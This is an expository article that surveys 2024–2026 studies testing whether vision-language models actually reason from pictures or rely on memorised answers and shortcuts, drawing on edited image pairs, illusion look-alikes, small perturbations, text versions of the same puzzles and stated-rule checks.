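Most of the image-based results in this dispute come from small Qwen models, and Chu and colleagues' come from one Llama model, which is a narrow basis for a general claim about training methods. In *VisGym* (2026), the same supervised fine-tuning generalized better to harder visual tasks with Qwen3-VL-8B than with the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Generalization in the newer model may depend less on the training method.

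The design of the network can matter even more. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) describes tests on videos where a ball is under one of several cups and the cups swap places. After supervised fine-tuning, an ordinary vision-language model scored 100 and 91.6 percent on two sets of short games, but only 37 and 38 percent on longer ones, where guessing gives about 33 percent. A fine-tuned model with a recurrent memory, which it updates as the video plays, scored 91 and 99 percent on the longer games. It had trained on at most 30 swaps but still found the ball 84 percent of the time after 100.

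## Editing the picture to see whether the answer follows

Outsiders can apply the working test to a commercial model even though they can't retrain it on puzzles of their choice. They show it a picture, change one detail and ask the same question again.

### Why both kinds of edit are necessary

Suppose each question has five options:

| Way of answering | Edit that changes the right answer | Irrelevant edit |
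|---|---|---|
| Procedure, carried out without mistakes | Changes to the new right answer | Stays the same |
| Ignoring the picture | Stays the same, so it fails | Stays the same, so it passes |
| Guessing at random | Changes 80 percent of the time, so it can seem to pass | Changes 80 percent of the time, so it fails |

If researchers only count changed answers, a model that guesses looks responsive to the edits. It gets both pictures of a pair right only 4 percent of the time, so a score that requires two right answers is much harder to achieve by guessing. Researchers can also use edits that don't affect the right answer to measure how often a model changes its answer for no good reason. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that uses four types of edit, such as recolouring an object or swapping the positions of two, and separates the pairs by whether the right answer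 changes.

### VisualFLIP

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, made 687 pairs of pictures in which a small edit changes the right answer. The question is the same for both pictures. There are four kinds of edit:

- *Count.* The edit adds, removes or duplicates objects, such as tiger faces in a cluttered scene.
- *Attribute.* It changes a colour, label or number, such as a weight from 8 to 4 kilograms.
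- *Position.* It moves or turns objects, or changes the order in which a pencil line passes a set of shapes.
- *Rule.* It changes something that determines how the objects relate to the answer. For example, it may change the axis across which a symbol is reflected, or turn a mirror so that a laser beam ends somewhere else.

For 515 of the pairs, a program stored the scene as a list of objects and values, changed one of them, computed both answers and drew both pictures. The other 172 pairs started from MATH-Vision problems. A model planned each of these edits, and an image generator carried it out. Zhu and colleagues checked the pairs by hand.

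They report two scores. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model gets both pictures right. The collapse rate measures failure to update:

collapse rate = pairs with the same answer to both pictures, right for one of them ÷ pairs with at least one right answer

Suppose a model gets both pictures right in 50 of 100 pairs, one right in 30 and neither in 20. Its pair accuracy is 50 percent. If it gives the same answer to both pictures in 20 of the 30 pairs with one right, its collapse rate is 20 ÷ 80, or 25 percent. The collapse rate excludes the 20 pairs where the model got neither picture right, so it doesn't count puzzles that the model couldn't solve at all.

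Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models in May 2026, showing each picture in a separate conversation. The table gives results for eight of them, in percent. The first five columns show pair accuracy.

| Model | Count | Attribute | Position | Rule | All pairs | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.9 | 90.5 | 70.7 | 68.6 | 81.2 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 83.6 | 90.5 | 69.3 | 66.1 | 80.2 | 6.8 |
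| GPT-5.5 | 85.6 | 86.4 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.2 | 74.0 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 57.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 53.8 | 47.3 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.6 | 39.9 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 20.9 | 40.0 | 20.3 | 23.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.4 | 12.8 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 53.0 |

The best models updated their answers far more reliably than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, but still failed on about three in ten pairs with a changed position or rule. The models were instructed not to write out their reasoning, and most ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better if they could reason more.

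A low collapse rate does not mean that a model solves most pairs. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest rate of all 24 models but solved fewer than half of the pairs. Its other scores imply that it got exactly one picture right in about a quarter of the pairs, and nearly always gave a different wrong answer, or none, for the other picture. An answer that runs out of space counts as no answer, which lowers the collapse rate. By the same calculation, when GPT-4o got only one picture right, it gave the same answer for the other about three quarters of the time.

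Models most often failed to update their answers when the edit was small. When Zhu and colleagues changed more of the relevant objects, the collapse rate fell. In some of these failures, the model may therefore have missed the edit rather than detected it and still given a memorised answer.

As a control, they made edits of the same size in parts of the picture that didn't matter:

| Model | Changed its answer after a relevant edit (%) | Changed its answer after an irrelevant edit (%) |
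|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81 | 40 |
| GLM-4.6V | 77 | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 76 | 25 |

GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 40 percent of the irrelevant edits, so many of its changes may have had little to do with the evidence. If only relevant edits were counted, it would seem more responsive than Qwen3-VL-235B.

The results also depend on whether the model has already answered the question. When Zhu and colleagues showed the edited picture later in the same conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus's pair accuracy fell from 80.2 to 49.3 percent, mostly because it stuck to its first answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy barely changed, and GPT-4o's rose from 23.3 to 31.0 percent. A test that shows both pictures in one conversation therefore partly measures how a model's first answer affects its second.

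### What a correct update leaves open

If a model's answer changes correctly after relevant edits and stays the same after irrelevant ones, the answer depends on the right evidence, but we still don't know which steps the model carried out. In the flower puzzle, adding five flowers inside the rectangle but outside the triangle also makes the page more crowded, so a network that relies on density would raise its answer too. Adding flowers outside the rectangle would reveal this shortcut, but researchers have to think of a shortcut before they can design an edit to test for it.

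A model's failure to change its answer after an edit is also ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't separate memorised answers, assumptions taken from language and misread pictures. The edit itself may be at fault too, since an image generator can leave the new answer unclear. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes how hard it is to generate unambiguous edited pictures.

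### Pictures that contradict what the model knows

An edit is especially revealing when the answer before the edit is also common knowledge. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test of five models on three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The models counted the legs correctly only 2.12 percent of the time, and 94.14 percent of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number. If the models had only had trouble counting, their errors should have been more varied.

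This problem hasn't disappeared. In an example from *BaseRSI* (November 2026), closed-source models saw a rhea, a large flightless bird, drawn with three legs. They answered "two" in all 21 runs, across seven levels of reasoning effort. We can't tell from one picture how common such errors still are.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) argues that models often detect the unusual detail but that their learned expectations override it. When three models had eight attempts at each question instead of one, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose by 15 to 22 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because extra attempts would also help a model that was guessing.

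Concept Hacking applies the same idea to basic knowledge about the physical world. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) took 45 questions and altered the relevant part of each picture to reverse the right answer. In one example, a bridge seems to narrow in the distance because of perspective, but the right answer is that its width is constant. In the altered picture, the bridge does narrow.

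| Original picture | Altered picture | How Li and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the concept |
| Right | Wrong | The model uses a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | The model lacks the concept and is right by accident |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the concept |

If a question has only two possible answers, a model that gets only one of the two pictures right must have given the same answer to both. A model that assumes bridges keep their width gets the original right, while one that answers "narrows" whenever two edges converge gets the altered picture right. Neither has distinguished perspective from a real taper, although in the table only the first counts as using a shortcut.

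Most of the models scored above chance but below people on both kinds of picture, and almost none did equally well on both. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, while others did the reverse. A related study, *Evaluating Vision Language Models Through Concept Hacking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested 209 models on 45 pairs and found none that came near human performance.

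Li and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts or still lack basic concepts, but they found no simple relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility to the altered pictures. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that size alone didn't solve the problem than that it increased reliance on shortcuts. The altered pictures may also be harder to read, since a model has to notice that the bridge narrows more than perspective would explain.

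### Pictures that look like famous illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. A model that says the lines are equal may have compared them, or it may have recognised the figure and recalled the usual explanation. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) distinguished these possibilities by drawing the arrows with lines of obviously different lengths. He made similar changes to nine other illusions, such as replacing the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. He also made simple control pictures to check that the models could answer the basic questions.

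Of the eight models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini were the best at recognising real illusions, but they also mistook most of the look-alikes for illusions. When the prompt began "In the following visual illusion", they mistook all or nearly all of them. That prompt is misleading, so those errors may partly come from accepting the user's description. The other five models mistook fewer look-alikes for illusions, but they also did poorly on the other pictures. Ullman points out that a model that always answers "the blue line is longer" will be right about some look-alikes without comparing anything. The study used only ten illusions, so it shows that the problem exists but can't measure precisely how often it occurs.

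Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, found the same kind of error in text. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine language models, without extended reasoning, got 84.9 percent of the original riddles right but 50.7 percent of the altered ones. People got 50.5 percent of the originals and 80.5 percent of the altered ones right. The models were more likely to get an altered riddle wrong if they had memorised the original.

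Newer models do better on some questions about illusions. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 on newly drawn versions of 25 illusions. When asked for the physical facts, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 percent of the time. Haiku did so 3 percent of the time with extended thinking and 13 percent without it. In simple drawings with a real difference of 10 percent, such as one line longer than the other, Sonnet chose the correct side at least 99 percent of the time.

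These results don't rule out the shortcut that Ullman exposed. Watanabe included real differences only in pictures without arrowheads or other misleading elements. A model could therefore pass both tests by answering "equal" whenever it recognised a famous illusion and comparing the lines otherwise. A test using unequal lines with arrowheads would detect this shortcut.

When Watanabe asked the models how the pictures looked, he did find direct evidence of recognition. For figures such as the Kanizsa triangle, in which people see a triangle that isn't drawn, he made versions that don't produce the illusion. The models still reported a triangle in 90 to 100 percent of cases. But recognition can't explain all their answers, because when he reversed the misleading elements in other figures, the answers often reversed too.

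### Small changes that shouldn't matter

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, mainly studied changes that people would consider irrelevant. They tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures from a test called SEED-Bench. They made 24 altered copies of almost every picture:

| Change | Copies per picture | Copies with a changed answer (%) | Pictures with at least one changed answer (%) |
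|---|---|---|---|
| Shift sideways by up to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| Padding or cropping by up to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.5 | 16.9 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees in either direction | 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| Added text such as "Answer is B" | 3 | 19.2 | 23.9 |
| All changes, including rescaling | 24 | 7.9 | 37.6 |

The figure of 37.6 percent includes every picture for which the answer changed on at least one of its many copies, and some of the copies contain text that names an answer the model hadn't chosen. Even so, if the changed answers had been spread evenly and independently over the copies, about 86 percent of the pictures would have had at least one. The changes were therefore concentrated in a minority of the pictures, probably those on which the model was already unsure.

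Ordinary accuracy scores don't show most of this. In the run for which Wani and colleagues give counts, rotation changed 390 of 6,986 answers from right to wrong and 262 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by less than two points, although about one answer in eight changed.

Larger models weren't more stable. The 4B version of Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 2B version, but at least one change affected its answer for 47.6 percent of pictures. In the Gemma 3 family, the share rose from 47.1 percent for the 4B model to 67.1 percent for the 12B model. Wani and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity could change considerably while its answer stayed the same, especially after they added text.

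In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report that tiny differences introduced by ordinary image capture and processing can change a model's final answer. They suggest that the effects of these differences accumulate as the model reasons. Long answers may therefore add to the problem.

### When a changed answer after rotation is correct

Wani and colleagues warn that rotating or shifting a picture can affect questions about spatial relations. Suppose the cup from the earlier example is above the laptop, 10 degrees left of straight up. Turning the picture 30 degrees clockwise puts the cup 20 degrees right of it. If objects lie in every direction equally often, a 30-degree rotation swaps left and right in one case out of six.

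This matters for any benchmark that counts a changed answer after rotation as an error. If a fifth of its questions were about left and right, a perfect model would change its answer on about 3 percent of the rotated copies, all of which the benchmark would count as errors. The right answer can also depend on what "left" means, because a person may mentally straighten a tilted photograph before answering.

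A benchmark can avoid this by recalculating the answer after each rotation or leaving out questions that depend on direction. In their work on geometry problems, Zou and colleagues used rotated copies only when the answer stayed the same. Wani and colleagues leave a breakdown by question type to future work, so we don't know how many of the answers that changed after rotation were errors.

They ran a smaller check with edits that can't move anything in the picture. On 100 pictures from another dataset, blurring changed 8.0 percent of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers and image compression changed 7.4 percent. The model's answers are therefore unstable even when the spatial relations stay the same, although blurring can hide details that a question depends on.

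### Memorised diagrams, recalled facts and language cues

Models can also get the right answer from different kinds of memory. In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to separate three shortcuts by testing 15 open models with questions about 1,500 Wikipedia diagrams, which the models had probably seen in training.

To test whether the models had memorised the diagrams, the researchers redrew the facts in each one as a simple network of labelled links. A model that uses the facts should do at least as well on this version, while one that relies on memory of the original should do worse. The models scored only about 2 percentage points higher on the original diagrams. Even this small difference may not come from memorisation, because the redrawn networks may be hard to read. The models did better when given the same facts as sentences than with either kind of picture.

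Chi and colleagues estimated the effect of recalled knowledge at about 5 percent. The models were worse at identifying what was in a diagram than at answering supposedly harder questions about relationships, background knowledge and conclusions. They could have answered some of those questions from general knowledge, but the questions may also have had easier answer options.

The clearest evidence concerns cues in the wording. This experiment replaced each diagram with a blank picture, removing the information needed to work out the answer, as the candidates-only tests did for matrix puzzles. The models still scored above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and Chi and colleagues put the effect at about 15 percent. The largest model was once asked which colour represented a television channel in a missing graph. It correctly answered teal, with the explanation that the colour would probably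 be distinctive.

The three estimates come from different comparisons, so they can't be added to get the total share of answers that depend on shortcuts. The small effect for memorised diagrams applies only to these 15 models and to the way Chi and colleagues redrew the facts.

### Tests of the models of late 2026

Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, tested whether models take the shortcut of judging a three-dimensional scene by measurements in the flat picture. In one scene, a cube looks too wide to pass between two other objects because it is closer to the camera. The cube spans 132 pixels in the picture and the gap spans 60, but on the ground the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it would fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, said it wouldn't.

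Dan balanced the statements so that the flat cue was right for exactly half of them. The three models were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the cue was right. On the medium-difficulty scenes, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0 percent when the cue was right and 61.0 percent when it was wrong. Dan notes that the gap alone doesn't prove that a model uses the cue, since the scenes where the cue is wrong may be harder for other reasons. The gap was 7 to 29 points after excluding two relations for which this was a particular concern.

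The pairs in *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) require a longer calculation. Each picture shows a chain reaction of balls, ramps, seesaws and dominoes, and the model has to say which people the chain reaction will kill. The two pictures in a pair differ in one measurement, which decides whether one person survives. In one pair, widening a seesaw's counterweight from 1.25 to 1.50 grid squares stops the seesaw's spikes from coming down on someone. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer between the two pictures, so it would have passed a test that only counted changed answers, but it got both pictures wrong. It predicted that the person would die in the safe version and survive in the deadly one.

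A model that gives the same answer to both pictures is right about the person whose fate changes 50 percent of the time and never gets both pictures completely right. The best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, were right about this person at most 75 percent of the time and got both pictures completely right in at most 40 percent of pairs. These models' scores come from 62 of Ferrara's 427 pairs.

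Ferrara then gave the models hints. Telling them which step decided the outcome helped little, but when he wrote out the calculation for that step and gave the quantities it required, they were right about the deciding person 80 to 92 percent of the time. Without this hint, the models would have had to work out some of those quantities, such as a ball's speed on arrival, because they aren't visible in the picture. The models could usually finish the calculation once it was set up, but they didn't reliably set it up themselves.

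## Giving the same puzzle as text to separate seeing from solving

The models that predicted chain reactions badly might have misread the drawings. To check, Ferrara replaced each picture with text giving the exact position, shape and material of every object. On 124 items, the text raised the accuracy of the Claude 5.5 models by at most 6 percentage points when they had no hints, so misreading explained few of their mistakes.

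Other puzzles give the opposite result. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.5 percent of a set of puzzles made of photographs, but 90 percent when it got the words the photographs stood for. Low accuracy on pictures may therefore come from misreading them rather than from a shortcut.

### How much of the puzzle the text solves

Text versions differ in how much of the work they do for the model. The bee puzzle, for example, could become any of these:

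| What the text contains | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| The corners of the rectangle and the triangle, and the position of every flower | Work out which flowers are inside each shape, then count |
| For each flower, whether it is inside the rectangle and whether it is inside the triangle | Select the right flowers and count them |
| The number of flowers in each region | Pick the right number |

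If a model fails with the picture but succeeds with the first text, it can probably carry out the procedure once it knows where everything is. Success with the third text is evidence only that the model understood the question.

Text can also make a puzzle harder. In a picture of a 30 by 30 ARC grid, each cell touches the one below it, but when text lists the grid row by row, 29 other numbers separate the two. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, point out that people find ARC tasks much harder as text.

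Text can even introduce shortcuts. In the 2 by 2 ARC task, the wrong rule "fill the grid with the largest number" can be used only when the puzzle is given as text, because coloured squares have no numbers to compare.

### Adding a description, then the rule

PuzzleVQA consists of 2,000 pictures of patterns of numbers, colours, shapes, sizes or two of these combined. In *The Jumping Reasoning Curve?*, Toh, Chia and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's models the picture and question alone, then added a correct description of the picture, and finally added an explanation of the pattern. The table shows the percentage of right answers when the models had no options to choose from.

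| Model | Picture | Picture and description | Picture, description and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.8 | 70.1 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 63.6 | 80.2 | 92.5 |
| o3 (high effort) | 77.6 | 89.3 | 95.1 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 80.3 | 90.0 | 94.2 |

GPT-4o had trouble both seeing the pictures and finding the rules, since each addition raised its score by about 20 points. The newer reasoning models had less trouble with both.

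Results varied widely between kinds of puzzle, which the averages don't show. On size puzzles, the description raised o4-mini's score from 79.5 to 100 percent, so the model could find the pattern when given the sizes as text. On shape puzzles, it scored 57.0 percent without the description and 54.0 percent with it, but 94.0 percent with the rule. It had apparently recognized the shapes well enough but failed to find what they had in common. On puzzles that combine numbers and sizes, however, adding the rule to the description lowered o4-mini's score from 77.5 to 60.5 percent.

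Toh and colleagues also used AlgoPuzzleVQA, which has 18 kinds of puzzle with known solving procedures, such as mazes, clocks and box pushing. With answer options, scores rose from 25.4 percent for GPT-4 Turbo to 65.4 percent for o4-mini. Without options, o4-mini scored 45.1 percent. Its drop was largest on clock puzzles, from 91 to 13 percent. A rough reading of the clock hands may be enough to pick the closest option, much as a rough count was often enough in SMART-101, so multiple-choice scores can overstate how accurately a model reads an image.

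### Photographs that stand for words

The photograph puzzles that were so difficult for Claude Opus 5.5 come from *CREATE*, by Yang, Jangra and Muresan (2026). Three photographs each stand for a word, and the solver has to find a fourth word that connects them. In one puzzle, the photographs show a grasshopper, a sidecar and a screwdriver. The answer is "cocktail", because each is also the name of a drink.

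The table gives results for 80 puzzles, in percent. Each of the 25 people tried 16 puzzles, with up to three attempts at each.

| Solver | Photographs, with a plain question | Photographs, with the task explained | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5 | 23.8 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.0 | 13.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.8 | 6.3 | 51.3 |
| People | 22.8 | not tested | not tested |

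Part of Opus's trouble was understanding the task. Its score rose by 20 points when the prompt explained that the solver had to look for other meanings of the words.

The text version also removes part of the puzzle, because the solver no longer has to choose a name for what each photograph shows. A photograph of a screwdriver could stand for "tool", "handle" or "screwdriver", and the solver has to find the name that leads to a cocktail. A model can recognise everything in the photographs and still not find the right names.

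Even when a model working from the photographs named all three words correctly, which happened in 146 runs, it found the connection only 26 percent of the time. Given the same words as text, the models found it 53 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pictures interfere with the search for a connection. The models did often rely too much on what the pictures showed. For a spiral shell, a bent elbow and a wagon wheel, one answered "spiral" when the right answer was "pasta". But some of the difference may arise because words inferred from photographs are less certain than words given as text.

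### Sorting failures into misreading and misreasoning

Some researchers have tried to measure how many failures come from each cause. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 abstract puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. In the paper's February 2026 version, the models averaged 27.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing and 90.4 percent for people. The highest-scoring model, o3, could crop, enlarge and rotate the pictures and run Python code, and it scored 50.2 percent. Without o3, the average is 25.8 percent. GPT-5.1 scored 29.3 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28.7 percent.

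To find out why models failed, the researchers wrote two kinds of follow-up question for each puzzle. One kind asked about a single detail of the picture, such as the number of red circles. The other gave the relevant facts and the rule in words, and asked what followed from them. They used these to sort the failures of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small Qwen models:

| Follow-up questions that the model got wrong | Share of failures (%) |
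|---|---|
| Only questions about the picture | 56 |
| Both kinds | 43 |
| Only the question in words | 1 |

The models got the question in words wrong in 44 percent of the failures, even though it stated both the correct facts and the rule. Misreasoning was therefore common, although it seldom occurred alone. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that the problem is almost entirely one of perception, and suggest that the failures in the second row are mostly misreadings that then caused mistakes in reasoning. But misreading the picture couldn't have caused the wrong answers to the question in words.

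The method also makes the last row small, because a failure counts as pure misreasoning only if the model answers every question about the picture correctly. If a puzzle has four such questions and a model gets each one right half the time, it will answer all four correctly only one time in 16, however badly it reasons. In this study, the models' error rates on the picture questions ranged from 31 percent for colour to 74 percent for counting. The sample was also small, as the published percentages correspond to about 55 failures per model.

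Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about puzzles that resemble ARC. They had a vision-language model describe each picture separately, so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle using the descriptions. This worked much better than solving it directly. A weak model given a strong model's descriptions did nearly as well as the strong model by itself. From the models' reasoning, they traced about 80 percent of the failures to perception. However, they assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, so a model that misread the picture and would also have missed the rule was counted only as having misread the picture.

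How much an accurate description of the picture helps also depends on how well the model reasons. In *Lost in Perception* (2026), models received accurate, human-written descriptions of the pictures in physics problems they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash then solved 61 percent of these problems, but Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7 percent. The share of failures due to misreading therefore depends on the model as well as the puzzles.

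### Copying the board

A more direct way to detect misreading is to ask the model to copy the puzzle without solving it. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* with puzzles from SPaRC, a collection based on the video game *The Witness*. The solver must draw a path through a grid from a start to an exit while obeying rules set by symbols on the board. A model gives its path as a list of coordinates.

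They presented the same 500 puzzles in several ways. Qwen 3.5 397B, the best of the seven open models they tested, scored as follows:

| Form of the puzzle | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain picture | 14.4 |
| Picture with a coordinate in each cell and words in place of symbols | 48.4 |
| Text only | 38.0 |

In the copying test, the model had to write down the contents of every cell, and a program compared the result with the real board. From the plain picture, Qwen identified 69 percent of the starts and 48 percent of the exits. It recognised only 21 percent of the gaps, where the path can't pass, and mistook 65 percent of them for open path. A solver that makes this mistake can search perfectly and still go straight through a gap. From the labelled picture, Qwen identified every start, exit and gap, and nearly all the symbols.

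Qwen solved 34 percentage points more of the puzzles with the labels, so misreading the plain picture had caused many of its failures. But it still failed on more than half of the labelled boards, although it could copy them almost perfectly, so those failures are unlikely to come from misreading. The models' paths show a similar pattern. Averaged over all seven models, the share of paths that connected the right start and exit rose from 11.8 percent to about 90 percent with the best labels, but the share that avoided cells containing symbols stayed between 60 and 68 percent across all versions of the picture.

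Qwen scored ten points lower on the text version than on the labelled picture, so a text score isn't an upper limit on how well a model can reason. Kaesberg and colleagues point out that the labelled picture keeps the board's layout, which the text flattens into lines.

Misreading can also stop a model from learning. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on these puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, its score rose from 0.2 to 0.4 percent with plain pictures and from 1.2 to 5.8 percent with labelled ones. A model that almost never finds the exit gets too few rewards to learn how to reach it.

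### Puzzles in which looking is part of the procedure

These comparisons assume that a model can first read the picture and then reason about what it read. But in some puzzles, each thing the solver sees determines where it has to look next. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) designed three such tasks and used them to test models from spring 2025.

In Berman and Deng's scavenger hunt, a grid contains coloured shapes, each with a label naming another shape. The solver starts at one shape, such as the blue square, goes to the shape its label names, and continues for two to four steps. The answer is the colour of the last shape. Most models did little better than guessing, which gives about 9 percent, but o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much higher. Small print wasn't the problem, because when three models were asked to read a single label, including two that did badly on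 the hunt, each got 20 out of 20 right.

About 30 percent of the labels name a shape that isn't in the grid. A person who reached one of these would notice the mistake and go back, but none of the models did.

In another task, the solver follows a wire from a numbered port to one of several components. When all the wires had the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 27 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for guessing. Nearly every model did better when each wire had its own colour, since it could then match the colours at the two ends without following the wire. With five colours, matching narrows the choice to a few components. The models may have been unable to trace a wire, or able to do so only very unreliably.

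A text version would make either task easy, because it would list which label is on which shape, or which port leads to which component. For Jake's puzzle, it would list which circles the lines connect. Given "0–1, 0–2, 1–2, 1–3, 2–3", a model can list the routes without tracing any lines. Success with the text would be good evidence that the model can list routes, but not that it can find them in a picture.

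### Turning the picture into input for a program

Vis2State has the model write its own text version. Jin, Liu and Qian (2026), in *Vis2State*, introduced the method in November 2026. It needs no extra training, and the model works like this:

1. It inspects the picture with tools that crop regions, measure colours and outline connected patches of one colour.
2. It writes down a "state", a structured list of the objects, positions, rules and goal that matter for the puzzle.
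3. It writes a program that computes the answer from the state, without access to the picture.
4. It runs the program, then uses the result or error message to decide whether to look again, correct the state, correct the program or answer.

In one puzzle, the player has to push a box to a flag in as few pushes as possible. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered two when asked directly, after putting the flag in the wrong place and overlooking a wall. With Vis2State, it recorded the positions of the box, flag, wall and player, and its program searched through the legal pushes and found the correct minimum of four.

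Jin and colleagues compared the complete method with direct answers and with each kind of tool alone. All scores in the table are percentages for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Test | Direct answer | Inspection tools only | Programs only | Vis2State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 82.3 | 92.1 | 90.0 | 97.8 |
| PuzzleVQA | 85.2 | 92.1 | 89.5 | 93.3 |
| VisualPuzzles | 61.6 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 75.0 |
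| VisuLogic | 35.5 | 43.0 | 37.7 | 49.1 |

The inspection tools alone helped more than the programs alone on every test, which suggests that this model had more trouble seeing the puzzles than solving them. Requiring the model to write down an explicit state added less. Vis2State scored 6 points higher on VisuLogic than a version with both kinds of tool but no required state, and 0.9 to 1.6 points higher on the other tests, while writing 1.7 to 2.8 times as much text.

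The state also allows a stricter test of the procedure. Jin and colleagues edited details in the state, left the program unchanged, and checked whether it still answered correctly, much as other studies did by editing pictures. They used 200 questions from each of two tests, AlgoPuzzleVQA and PuzzleVQA, all of which the programs had originally answered correctly. When the edit changed the right answer, the programs were right 98.0 percent of the time on AlgoPuzzleVQA and 93.5 percent on PuzzleVQA. When it didn't, they were right 100 and 98.5 percent of the time. A program that had only stored its answer would have failed every time the right answer changed, so most of these programs contained a procedure that worked for more than one instance, at least for puzzles the model had already solved.

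The strongest models' scores still vary widely on the ordinary picture versions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 86.3 percent on PuzzleVQA, the highest among the scores Jin and colleagues collected for other models, and 81.3 percent on AlgoPuzzleVQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.5 percent on VisualPuzzles, close to the human median of 75.0 percent. VisuLogic, which includes folding and rotating figures, is harder for both people and models. People averaged 51.4 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.8 percent, GPT-5.5 43.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 32.6 percent.

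Vis2State helped much more with some kinds of puzzles than with others. On VisuLogic, it raised DeepSeek's score on puzzles about position from 38.2 to 68.4 percent, but on spatial puzzles only from 37.7 to 39.8 percent. On PuzzleVQA's shape puzzles, the score barely changed, from 70.5 to 72.0 percent. o4-mini had done better on those same shape puzzles when given the rule, but not when given a correct description, so a model can have an accurate record of every shape and still miss the rule that connects them.

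## Checking the stated rule and the internal representation

A solver can produce the right ARC grid with the wrong rule. In one published task, each input is a row of coloured cells, and the output is the colour in the middle of the row. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right output with a different rule: find the rarest colours, sort them by their code numbers and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. These invented rows show how the two rules can agree:

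| | Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 7 4 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Demonstration | 2 2 7 2 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Test | 9 6 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Another test | 5 8 3 | 8 | 5 |

The rules give the same answer for the row 9 6 2 but different answers for the row 5 8 3. If three different colours come in random order, Claude's rule is right one time in three, so it would pass ten such tests about once in 59,000 attempts. Researchers can detect a rule like this by using more test inputs or asking the model to state its rule. If they have access to the network, they can also examine its internal activity.

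### Asking for the rule

The task comes from ConceptARC, a set of 160 ARC-style tasks designed to be fairly easy for people (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023, *The ConceptARC Benchmark*). The set has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and each task has three test inputs. Moskvichev and colleagues showed the tasks as pictures to 415 people and asked them to describe their solution after each right answer.

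In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models the same 480 test inputs, once as grids of numbers and once as pictures. The models had to produce the output grid and state the rule. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. An intended rule captures the concept the task's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the demonstrations in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. When four judges classified the same 192 rules, pairs of judges agreed 85 percent of the time on average.

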